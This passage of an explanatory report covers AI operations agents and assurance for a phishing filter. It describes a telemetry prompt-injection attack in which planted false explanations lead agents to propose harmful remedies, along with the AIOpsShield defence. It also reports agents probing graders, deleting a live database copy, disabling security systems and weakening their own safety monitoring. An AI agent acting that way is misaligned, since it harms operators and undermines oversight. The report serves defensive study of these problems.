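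Restarting a slow server is fine when it cures a harmless bug. But if the server is slow because an intruder is using it to mine cryptocurrency, a restart may remove the symptom and the evidence while leaving open the way the intruder got in.

AIOpsLab's faults are also fairly easy, since most occur one at a time in an otherwise quiet system. Clark and colleagues added hardware faults, simultaneous faults and background noise. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the new kinds. The second figure is rough because there were only 13 new problems, and it did better on them with noise than without. When a disk returned occasional errors, the agents attributed the errors to the application and never proposed checking the disk.

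Newer models have done well on a different set of tasks. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 repair and set-up jobs, three times each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks that the service worked again, but only 80.9% of the checks that the repair would last, for example through a restart. They passed 38.9% of the checks for cleaning up afterwards, though the clean-up checks came from only two jobs.

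Gao and colleagues also used a language model to look for dangerous commands in the agents' records. It flagged 27 of 16,511, though the audit was incomplete. Most were attempts to look at the grading system. A few were destructive shortcuts, such as deleting a live copy of a database's data or switching off a security system on seven machines because one of its profiles was faulty.

Tian and colleagues ran the hardest of these tests. About 60 faults occurred in an hour, each lasting four to twelve minutes, and the agents got credit for grouping the alerts, finding the cause and repairing the fault before it ended. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A fixed set of rules with no language model ranked second of ten methods, with 33.5 points out of 100. The top method also used fixed rules to group alerts, and called a language model only for diagnosis and planning.

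| Tested by | Test | Best single-attempt result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 86 AIOpsLab tasks | 58.1% solved (GPT-4o-mini in a system of several agents) |
| Clark and colleagues | 90 problems in SREGym, without noise | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired (Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Gao and colleagues | 12 InfraBench jobs | 77.8% of attempts perfect (Claude Code with Claude Fable 5) |
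| Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults per run | 41.3 points out of 100 (Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5) |

These results can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and scoring differ. Tian and colleagues deliberately used far more faults than occur in a normal hour, and spent less than $8 on each run. The strongest models would probably do better on an ordinary day. In their study, one agent fully handled none of the faults in the long runs but 16.7% in runs with only five.

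Evidence from real operations is scarcer. *Diviner* (2026) reports that the time from detecting an incident to containing it was about 52% shorter when an agent investigated the cause. This was not a controlled experiment, so the incidents may have differed in other ways. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of investigations and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. The evidence is weaker still for agents that make repairs themselves. Neither of the two such agents in the audit by Zhao and colleagues had controlled results from a production system.

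### What AIOps does for the filter's security

Faster repairs can reduce the harm from an outage. If the mail server delivers unscored mail while the filter is down, about seven phishing messages reach users every minute. Shortening an outage from 60 minutes to 30 would keep out about 210 phishing messages.

But the filter misses 100 phishing messages even on a day when every server runs perfectly, and AIOps neither tests nor improves the model's resistance to evasion. When a phisher rewords a message until it passes, memory use, response times and error rates all stay normal, so the AIOps software has nothing to detect. The company still needs to run adversarial tests before release and monitor the filter's decisions afterwards.

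AIOps and MLOps overlap when the fault comes from the model. For example, this week's filter may be slow because its model is larger than last week's. AIOps software can detect the slowdown, but reinstalling last week's model is a model release, so it should go through the release service with the usual signature and version checks. If an operations agent could write to the model store directly, anyone who took over the agent could replace the filter.

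The agent needs the same life-cycle controls as the filter, because changing only its model can alter the results considerably. Tian and colleagues measured failed or slow traffic under each agent as a percentage of the amount when nobody intervened. For one simple agent, the figure was 87% with Kimi K2.5 and 101% with GPT-5.6 Luna. For another, it was 151% with Kimi K2.5 and 94% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The mail company should therefore repeat its tests whenever a supplier replaces the model inside an agent.

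### Misleading an agent through telemetry

Outsiders write some of the telemetry that an agent reads. The mail filter's logs contain addresses, subject lines and attachment names that the sender chooses. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same point about cloud services, whose logs record text from clients unchanged. A language model reading these logs is as open to prompt injection as it would be reading a stranger's document.

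Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) published the first security analysis of AIOps agents, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. They attacked three demonstration applications from AIOpsLab through public interfaces, with no inside knowledge or special access. The text they injected into the telemetry gave a plausible but false explanation for a fault and suggested a harmful remedy, such as reverting to a program version with known security flaws.

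Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with two kinds of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On average, the agent proposed or carried out the harmful remedy 90% of the time. In a smaller test, ordinary prompt injections never worked, and the agent recognised about half of them as malicious. A false explanation is harder to recognise because the agent is looking for explanations. False explanations also consistently evaded prompt-injection detectors, including ones from Microsoft and Meta.

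The attack succeeded less often with GPT-4.1 (84%) than with the older GPT-4o (96%). Current models may resist it better than either, but they are unlikely to be immune, since Kurakin and colleagues built attacking agents that beat even the most robust models.

The same study proposes a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent can read it. This is possible because most telemetry has a fixed format. It works in two stages:

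1. Before deployment, the defenders send a harmless marker through the application's inputs and search the telemetry for it. Software then writes a template for each kind of entry that contained the marker, showing which fields outsiders can fill.
2. During operation, the shield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels. A user name might become "User#12". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused a hundred errors. Engineers can still read the original log.

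When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the shield in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. However, the test did not include new attacks designed to beat the shield.

The shield misses any exposed field that the defenders didn't find. Updates can introduce new log messages, so the mail company would have to repeat the search for exposed fields at every release. The shield may also fail on telemetry with no regular structure. A language model helps to write the templates, so a person should check them. The shield doesn't stop an attacker who reaches the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

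Labels can also hide the cause of a fault. If an oddly formed attachment name crashes the scoring service, the agent receives only a label, so an engineer has to read the original log. The shield also does not alter genuine measurements, so an outsider who floods the service with messages can still set off alarms and trigger the agent to act.

### How much an agent may do

The mail company can limit its agent to advice, let it make repairs that a person has approved, or let it make a few repairs automatically. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for each degree of autonomy and finds it comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change systems.

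An agent that only gives advice can do little damage directly. If its diagnosis is wrong, staff lose some time, and they can ignore it. But they have to make every repair themselves, which is slow in the middle of the night.

When a repair needs human approval, the agent prepares it and a person authorises it. Bilal and colleagues recommend showing that person the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the check results, the gradual release plan, the rules for undoing the change and links to the evidence.

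Human approval may not stop an agent that an attacker has misled. In the telemetry study, agents often added true details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of a web server, which made it more convincing. The trials counted what the agents proposed, so they don't show how many proposals a person would have rejected. An approver should look for evidence that outsiders can't write, such as the company's own record of updates, and reject any fix based only on log text.

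The harm from waiting for approval depends on what the server does with incoming mail. If it queues the messages, a 15-minute wait delays about 10,000 of them, which most users will tolerate. If it delivers them unscored, about 100 phishing messages get through in that time.

Automatic repair makes most sense for small, reversible actions, with limits that ordinary code enforces. Yang and colleagues split their system into a part that plans, a part that can only read, and a part that can run only commands from a permitted list. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 58.1% of the AIOpsLab tasks, compared with 14.7% for a simple agent using the same model. Restricting permissions therefore doesn't have to make an agent less capable, although some of the gain may come from the system's different handling of memory. A false diagnosis can still lead the system to run a permitted command that does harm.

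To decide which actions need approval, a company could adapt a score that Bilal and colleagues propose for changes to networks:

> Risk = α × blast + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Blast is the share of the system that the change could affect, novelty is how much the change differs from those known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the tests exercise it. The company chooses the weights α, β and γ. With all three at 1/3, restarting one of the four scoring servers might have a blast of 0.25, a novelty of 0 and a coverage of 0.95, for a risk of 0.10. Rolling every server back to the previous version might have values of 1, 0.1 and 0.8, for a risk of 0.43. If the limit for automatic action is 0.2, the agent can do the restart on its own but needs approval for the rollback.

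The weights are guesses, and the score can miss security problems. Going back to an old version with a known flaw on a single server would get a low score, because the company has run and tested that version before. Yet this was the harmful remedy that agents accepted most often in the telemetry study (93% of the time). The company should add fixed rules for such cases, for example:

| Action | Permission |
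|---|---|
| Read metrics and shielded logs | Automatic |
| Restart one scoring server, at most twice an hour | Automatic |
| Return the scoring service to its previous version | An engineer approves, after checking for lost security fixes |
| Deliver unscored mail | The director in charge of email approves |
| Install new software, or change the model, the threshold, security settings or the agent's own monitoring | Never |

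The cap on restarts stops an outsider who can trigger alarms from making the agent restart servers endlessly. The ban on the agent changing its own monitoring addresses a problem that has already occurred. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

The company could start by letting the agent only propose repairs and having engineers judge each one. If they find nothing harmful in 300 proposed restarts, the true rate of harmful restart proposals is probably below about 1%, as with the filter's release gate. But most incidents in the trial will be ordinary faults, so to learn how the agent responds to false explanations in its logs, testers have to plant some in an isolated copy of the system.

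## Keeping the assurance evidence current

After a normal week, the mail filter's pipeline has stored a signed test report, a bill of materials and several days of logs. These records show that the pipeline tested the filter and what the results were, but not why 36 successful attacks out of 500 is good enough for 50,000 mailboxes, or whether last month's tests still count after a change. The company needs an assurance case to address those questions. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Continuous assurance means keeping the case valid as the model, data, surroundings and threats change.

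### What an assurance case adds

*AssuranceOps*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, compares an assurance case to a lawyer's case in court. One of its examples is the claim that an autonomous ship, which uses a vision model to help detect obstacles, can navigate safely in fog. The claim holds if both the vision model copes with poor visibility and the navigation system stays robust in those conditions. A pipeline can test the model on foggy pictures, but someone still has to argue that those pictures resemble the fog the ship will meet and that the crew won't rely on the system in unsafe ways.

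*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for the US Defense Department. Its top claim is that a system used within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life cycle. Under the framework, a system is "assured" only once the relevant people have enough confidence in that claim and have accepted the case for it, so passing the tests isn't enough.

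Kapusta and colleagues also explain why all the evidence should go into one argument. A penetration-testing team might look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. The robot can pass both reviews even though a crafted input could make it move dangerously, because neither team checked for that.

### A case for the mail filter

The mail company's top claim might read:

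> When the filter screens incoming mail for the company's customers, the risks from evasion, poisoning and takeover stay within the limits the director has accepted.

The case has one sub-claim for each of the three risks, and every piece of evidence has a condition under which it lapses.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | The evidence lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion causes losses of at most $150,000 a year | 500 fixed attacks | The model, the threshold or the mail server's rules change |
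| | Adaptive attacks with a phisher's access | A month passes, the model's design changes, or someone publishes a technique that the test left out |
| | Records of how fast analysts stopped recent campaigns | Three months pass, or the team loses staff |
| An attacker with 200 mailboxes can't get more than 20 of 1,000 chosen messages through by false reporting | Simulated poisoning | Three months pass, the handling of reports changes, or user reports exceed 3% of the training set |
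| | Comparison of filters trained with and without user reports | The training data change |
| The mail servers run only files that passed the tests | Signature and hash checks | The release service installs a new file |
| | Review of who can write to the model store or change the release rules | Three months pass, or anyone's permissions change |

Writing the argument down can expose a gap in it. The fixed attacks allow eight attempts each, but a phisher with 15 senders can make 300 a day, so the test alone can't support a claim about losses. The company also has to show that analysts stop a successful campaign quickly, so the table includes their response times.

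Some of the conditions are events and others are dates. Dates are useful for slow changes that nobody notices, but choosing them takes judgement. The company can base them on how quickly its past results changed. If the success rate of adaptive attacks rose from 6% to 9% over three months, it could pass the 10% limit in just over a month, so treating a test as valid for three months would be too long.

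### New training data, a new attack and a new use

Suppose first that the pipeline retrains the filter on another week of mail from the usual sources. The results of the fixed attacks, the comparison and the signature checks no longer apply, because they concern last week's data and file. The pipeline repeats all three and, if the filter passes, releases it without human approval. The adaptive test attacked an earlier filter, but it remains valid until its expiry date, on the assumption that a week of new data changes the filter only slightly. The company can check this assumption with little effort by saving the messages from the last adaptive test and running them against each new filter.

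A new source of data has wider effects. Suppose a partner company offers reports from its own users, which would raise the weekly total from 20,000 to 50,000. User reports would then make up 4.9% of the training set, above the 3% limit, so the results of the simulated poisoning would lapse too. Engineers would have to repeat the simulation with an attacker who can also open accounts at the partner. The director, who accepted the poisoning risk before this change, would have to decide whether to accept it with the partner's reports included. The pipeline would exclude those reports until then.

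Suppose nothing in the company changes, but researchers publish a way to beat phishing filters by moving part of the message into a calendar invitation. The model file still matches its signature, and nothing triggers the pipeline. An analyst has to notice the publication, for example by reading the monthly ATLAS releases, and mark the adaptive test as lapsed.

Testers then write 100 messages that use the technique. If none gets through, the technique's true success rate is probably below 3%, and the analyst can renew the evidence. If 30 get through, the evasion sub-claim no longer has support, and the director has to decide what to do until a better filter is ready.

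The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This makes sense for a weapon, but switching off the mail filter would let through all 10,000 of the day's phishing messages. The director would do better to keep the filter running and quarantine calendar invitations from new senders. The company should write this fallback into the case so that nobody has to devise it during an attack.

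A new use can invalidate even more of the case without changing any file. Suppose the company wants its AI assistant to act on any message that the filter scores below 0.1, without asking the user. The signature checks and the access review remain valid. But the evasion tests measured phishing aimed at people, and an assistant may carry out a strange request that a person may ignore. The assessors had also removed prompt injection from the threat list because the filter isn't a language model. That reason is no longer enough, since the filter would now be protecting one.

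The company therefore has to redo the risk assessment, build a new set of attacks and ask the director for a new decision. JSP 936 likewise requires the risk owner to understand a model's assumptions, known weaknesses and intended operating conditions before anyone reuses it.

### Which changes need a person's approval

The four frameworks below draw the line between automatic and human approval in different places, and some barely draw it at all.

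DNV wants assurance work to run alongside the pipeline and restart whenever the system changes, someone detects a problem or new evidence affects confidence in a claim. Engineers divide the assurance case into modules and re-verify only those that a change affects. For the mail filter, a new signing key would require re-verifying the takeover module but not repeating the poisoning tests. DNV sets no general rule about who approves what, so the people who write the case have to decide.

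Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. They treat retraining as a common kind of modification that a written protocol can cover. The developer must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unanticipated risks appear. However, the framework prescribes no roles or thresholds, so two teams could define "major" differently and both comply. The framework is also a proposal, and Kapusta and colleagues say it needs more detail before anyone can apply it.

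JSP 936 is binding policy for the UK Ministry of Defence. After an update such as retraining on new data, testers must check both new and existing behaviour, partly to make sure that the model hasn't got worse at something it used to do well. A substantial change to the computer or operating system that runs the model also requires a new demonstration of the model's performance. A material change that alters the overall risk triggers a new ethical risk assessment, and the residual risk determines who must approve the project. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Minor and moderate risks stay with the organisation concerned, which can delegate them.

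The fourth framework, in an annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), has ten levels, from first principles to monitoring, with a review at each. Under its "switchback" rule, every component change in a deployed version must go back to level 7, where engineers integrate the system, or to an earlier level. The annex also describes continuous deployment, in which software automatically puts a model into service once it has passed validation, but doesn't explain how to reconcile this with the switchback rule. If each weekly retraining counted as a component change, the mail filter would need at least 104 reviews a year, one at level 7 and one at level 8 every week.

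| Framework | What a pipeline can approve | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| DNV | Whatever the authors of the case allow | Whatever they reserve |
| Kapusta and colleagues | Routine retraining, if the protocol allows it | The top claim, and reassessment after major changes or unexpected risks |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Not stated, though every update must pass tests of old and new behaviour | Reuse of a model, and changes that alter the overall risk |
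| European Defence Agency | Deployment of a validated model | Any component change to the deployed version, through the level reviews |

Applied literally, the European rule is too slow for a filter that changes every week, and the American rule is too loose unless the company adds its own limits. The company could let the pipeline approve a retrained filter if the data come from the usual sources, the design is the same and none of the evidence has lapsed. A person would review all other changes.

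The pipeline should also compare each new filter with the last one that a person approved, and limit how many attack messages it can miss that the approved filter blocked. The release gate lets each new filter miss up to ten attack messages that the previous one blocked. If the messages are different each week and no filter recovers any, after 26 weeks the filter could miss 260 of 1,000 that it used to block, without ever failing the gate.

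### The risk of box-ticking

Automatic renewal makes it easy to stop thinking about the evidence. The pipeline can repeat the same 500 attacks every week and mark the sub-claim as supported, even if nobody has checked whether phishers still use those techniques. Staff may also prefer evidence that software can collect, such as test scores, to evidence that people must gather, such as interviews with analysts about what they missed. DNV says its method is "not about adding paperwork", but gives no measurements showing that teams using it release fewer bad models.

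The company can test whether its assurance case works. Engineers could periodically give an isolated copy of the pipeline a deliberately damaged filter, for example one trained on false reports or tested with the wrong threshold. If the pipeline approves the filter, at least one check is failing to catch what it should. A few such trials provide only weak evidence, though. If the pipeline rejects all of ten damaged filters, its true approval rate for such filters could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

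This problem is harder for AI developers because they understand their systems less well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new capabilities bring new complexity.

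### Developers who assess themselves

The people who build a system usually also choose the claims, the tests and the expiry dates, which tempts them to claim only what they already know they can show. JSP 936 reduces this problem by having a separate team verify the model on data that the developers haven't used. It also recommends independent ethics assurance for large projects. The mail company can set up a separate team too, but both teams would still report to managers who want releases to go ahead.

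An outsider can check the reasoning as well as the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report containing Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. It published an original and an updated review and described the differences. It also undertook to publish another review if the revised report contained further changes that materially affected its opinions, so the review has a stated condition for going out of date.

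Reviewers who see only a report or a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. An assessor has to be inside the company to check those procedures.

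Both Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting such assessors in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and set conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the six team members' conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

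OpenAI chose four assessors and gave each a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. That review is close to checking an assurance case, since it examines whether the evidence supports the claims. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

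The terms limit what these assessors can find and publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

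Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

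In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's team started, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of those companies. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

Funding is a further difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

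Embedded assessors therefore only partly answer the objection. They can see far more than an outside reviewer and have some freedom to publish bad news, but they work by agreement with the company they assess. Their findings also go out of date. Apollo's results will describe the models that existed during its four months, and a study of OpenAI's largest training run won't cover the next one.

The mail company couldn't attract METR, but it could hire a security firm for two weeks a year under a contract that lets the firm send its findings directly to customers. The firm would probably learn most by looking for flaws in the argument, such as a risk that none of the sub-claims covers, and leaving routine tests to the pipeline.

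### Updates that outrun the reviewers

A weekly release schedule leaves little time for human judgement. JSP 936 warns that in continuous release cycles, teams plan and write new code while they are still testing and monitoring earlier releases, so unresolved problems accumulate. The policy requires risk management to keep pace with the system but doesn't say how.

Three pieces of evidence for the mail filter lapse every week, and the pipeline can do all 156 of these renewals a year. The adaptive test needs 12 renewals a year, and the other three pieces need four each. People therefore have to handle 24 of the 180 scheduled renewals a year, or about one every two weeks.

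Unscheduled changes are harder to plan for. If new attacks, data sources and uses require three extra reviews a month and the staff can complete only two, 12 reviews will be waiting after a year. The company then has to hire reviewers or make fewer changes. If it does neither, people will start to approve cases without reading them.

Evidence will also sometimes lapse just as an urgent release is due. Blocking every such release could leave customers exposed to a new attack campaign, but the expiry dates mean nothing if the company always ignores them. The director could grant a written extension of, say, seven days, and the company could count the extensions. If the poisoning evidence needs an extension every quarter, either the test takes too long or nobody has time to run it.

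### Legal duties and dates

Several laws now require evidence of this kind or reports of incidents. The EU AI Act requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems and monitoring after they reach the market, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the United States, three states have passed laws on developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* sets out the duties in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audits in Illinois.

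| Law | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk management and monitoring throughout the life of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2027 |
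| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to those in New York and California; annual independent audits of large developers | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The Illinois audits partly address the complaint that developers can dismiss their assessors, since large developers will have to be audited. They may still be able to choose a friendly auditor.

None of these laws is likely to cover the mail filter. The EU Act doesn't list phishing detection as a high-risk use, and the company doesn't develop frontier models. Its customers may still ask for similar evidence, especially if they have to account for their own suppliers.

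## Whether life-cycle management reduces adversarial vulnerability

The frameworks and laws above are based on the assumption that managing a system's whole life cycle makes it harder to attack. There is reasonable evidence that some individual controls work, but hardly any from comparisons of managed and unmanaged systems.

### What would count as evidence

A good test would compare systems that do the same job and are equally exposed to outsiders, some with life-cycle security management and some without. The management works if attackers with the same access and effort succeed less often against the managed systems, or if those systems have fewer or smaller incidents in use.

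Suppose 40 companies run similar mail filters, and 20 of them, chosen at random, adopt the controls described so far. A year later, a red team spends a week attacking each company without knowing which ones adopted the controls. The team beats 12 of the 20 unmanaged filters and 5 of the 20 managed ones. Even if management had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time.

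Counting real incidents takes many more companies. The mail company's assessors put the chance of a model-store takeover at 2% a year. If life-cycle management halves that chance, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a halving of poisoning, at 10% a year, they would need about 430 in each group.

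### The SecMLOps experiment

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an experiment in *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They propose a framework that spreads security work across the whole life cycle and eight job roles, and they test part of it on a model that detects pedestrians in street photos. The photos come from CityPersons, a public dataset from German cities, with 2,975 training images and 500 test images.

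A pedestrian detector draws a box around each object it classifies as a person and gives the box a confidence score. If the operator accepts low scores, the detector misses few people but also mistakes many trees and signs for people. The experiment therefore uses the log-average miss rate, which covers several minimum scores. Testers adjust the minimum score to produce nine false-detection rates, from one per 100 images to one per image, and record the share of pedestrians missed at each. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of those nine shares. The main results count only pedestrians who are more than 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

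The researchers used three attacks:

- **Poisoning.** They gave each pedestrian label in the training data a 10% chance of having its centre moved to another object, such as a tree or streetlight.
- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method. The attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. It does this in a single step.
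- **DeepFool.** The attack estimates the smallest change that would alter the model's answer, makes it, and repeats until the image is just past that point.

They also combined four defences. CutMix pastes patches of training images into one another, which dilutes the poison. Early stopping ends training once the model stops improving on separate data. The other two are adversarial training, described earlier, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The table shows the miss rates with and without all four.

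| Attack | No defences | Four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences clearly help against these attacks, but they slow the detector from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

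Whether the defences are worth the extra misses on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen. If the figures are plain miss rates, the defences raise the miss rate by 1.5 percentage points on ordinary images and lower it by 20.7 points on images attacked with FGSM. So they reduce the total number of misses only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. A real car would probably encounter a much smaller share, although an attacker can choose the moment when a miss does the most harm.

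Adversarial training may also raise the miss rate by more than the table shows. In a separate set of training runs, Zhang and colleagues measured a miss rate of 11.3% without defences and 16.35% with adversarial training of the same strength and a slightly different early-stopping setting. If the increase is 5 points instead of 1.5, the break-even share rises to about 20% of images. Doubling the strength of the adversarial training raised the miss rate to 23.65%.

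### How much of the life cycle the experiment covered

The experiment compared a model trained with four techniques to one trained without them. The framework also calls for threat modelling, signed records, access control, monitoring and incident response, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of any of these. Zhang and colleagues still partly credit "continuous monitoring and adaptation" for the results. An engineer could get the same figures by adding the four techniques to a training script, without changing how the organisation works.

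Some of the four techniques may contribute little. When the researchers tested parts of the defence separately, the combination of early stopping and adversarial training usually did best. With 15% of the labels poisoned, this pair had a miss rate of about 30%, compared with 22% for all four techniques, 35% for CutMix alone and 40% for distillation. With all three attacks at their strongest, the pair missed more than 55% of pedestrians, while all four techniques together missed about 40%. But in some other settings, the pair did as well as all four, or better.

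None of the attacks was adaptive. FGSM uses the model's own gradients, so the attacker can see inside the model, but it changes the input in only one step. The researchers trained the model on a stronger, multi-step attack but did not test it against that attack. The MIT experiments showed that a model can resist a single-step attack almost perfectly and still fail completely against a multi-step one. That is less likely here because of the multi-step training, but a determined attacker could probably push the miss rate above 14.9%.

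The attacks also assume that the attacker can change the pixels in the detector's images. An attacker on the street would have to use something like a printed pattern or sticker, which the camera would see from changing angles and distances.

The paper gives a single figure for each condition, so it is hard to tell how much results vary between training runs. The undefended model missed 42.8% of small pedestrians under FGSM, but only 38.9% when the researchers had also poisoned it. Poisoning is unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few points may be chance. The main differences in the table are much larger.

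Zhang and colleagues also propose a release gate that requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under FGSM and DeepFool attacks at roughly the strengths they tested. They say these thresholds correspond to their own results, so it is unsurprising that their defended model can pass. Another organisation would have to choose thresholds based on the attacks it expects.

### Defences that weaken each other

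Life-cycle management combines defences at different stages, and these may not work well together. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built software to test such combinations. They began with 35 published techniques, including defences against evasion and poisoning as well as methods for protecting privacy, improving fairness, explaining decisions and proving who owns a model.

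Most of the 35 defences were unusable. Eleven had no public code, four worked on tabular data instead of images, and six had bugs that the researchers couldn't fix. They reproduced the other 14, sometimes after small repairs such as replacing outdated packages. A company that picks a defence for its published results may therefore be unable to run it.

The researchers then combined 11 of the techniques in more than 700 ways on a small image classifier. They compared their results with earlier research on 15 pairs of techniques and found that in 8 of the pairs, at least one technique weakened the other. For example, adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors after training. But removing suspicious examples before training worked well with adversarial training, and both defences improved by more than 5%.

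The order of the techniques sometimes mattered too. One technique removes outliers from the training data, and another adds a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets owners prove a model is theirs. With no other techniques applied, these two worked equally well in either order. But when adversarial training followed, the watermark was much easier to detect if the outliers had been removed first, which a team testing only pairs of techniques would have missed.

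Conflicts between defences are also hard to predict without running the experiment. Earlier researchers' method for predicting which defences are compatible predicted no conflict between adversarial training and later backdoor removal, but their own tests found one.

Some of the milder conflicts may be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues count a change of 2% as interference, but when they check whether a technique reproduces its published results, they accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs. They also used one dataset and one type of model, so a pair of techniques that conflicts on small photos might work well in a mail filter.

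These results support testing the finished system with every defence switched on, which is one part of life-cycle management. If the mail company's data engineers add a screen for user reports and its data scientists separately add adversarial training, each team may see an improvement in its own test while the combined filter gets worse. The company will notice this only if someone is responsible for the whole pipeline.

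### Field tests of military systems

Laboratory results may be weak evidence about systems in use. According to *SABER*, the web page of DARPA's red-team programme, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model.

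SABER's red team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes programme manager Nathaniel Bastian as saying that earlier work has been "overly focused on the model". SABER's team can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links, the training database or the software that serves the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the attackers will receive different amounts of information, to show how much access matters.

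Each system gets nine months of work, with experiments after months 1, 3, 6 and 9. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives this formula for how effective the red team is:

> R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money needed to produce the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to one. The programme's targets for R are 10%, 20% and then 40% above its value in the first experiment.

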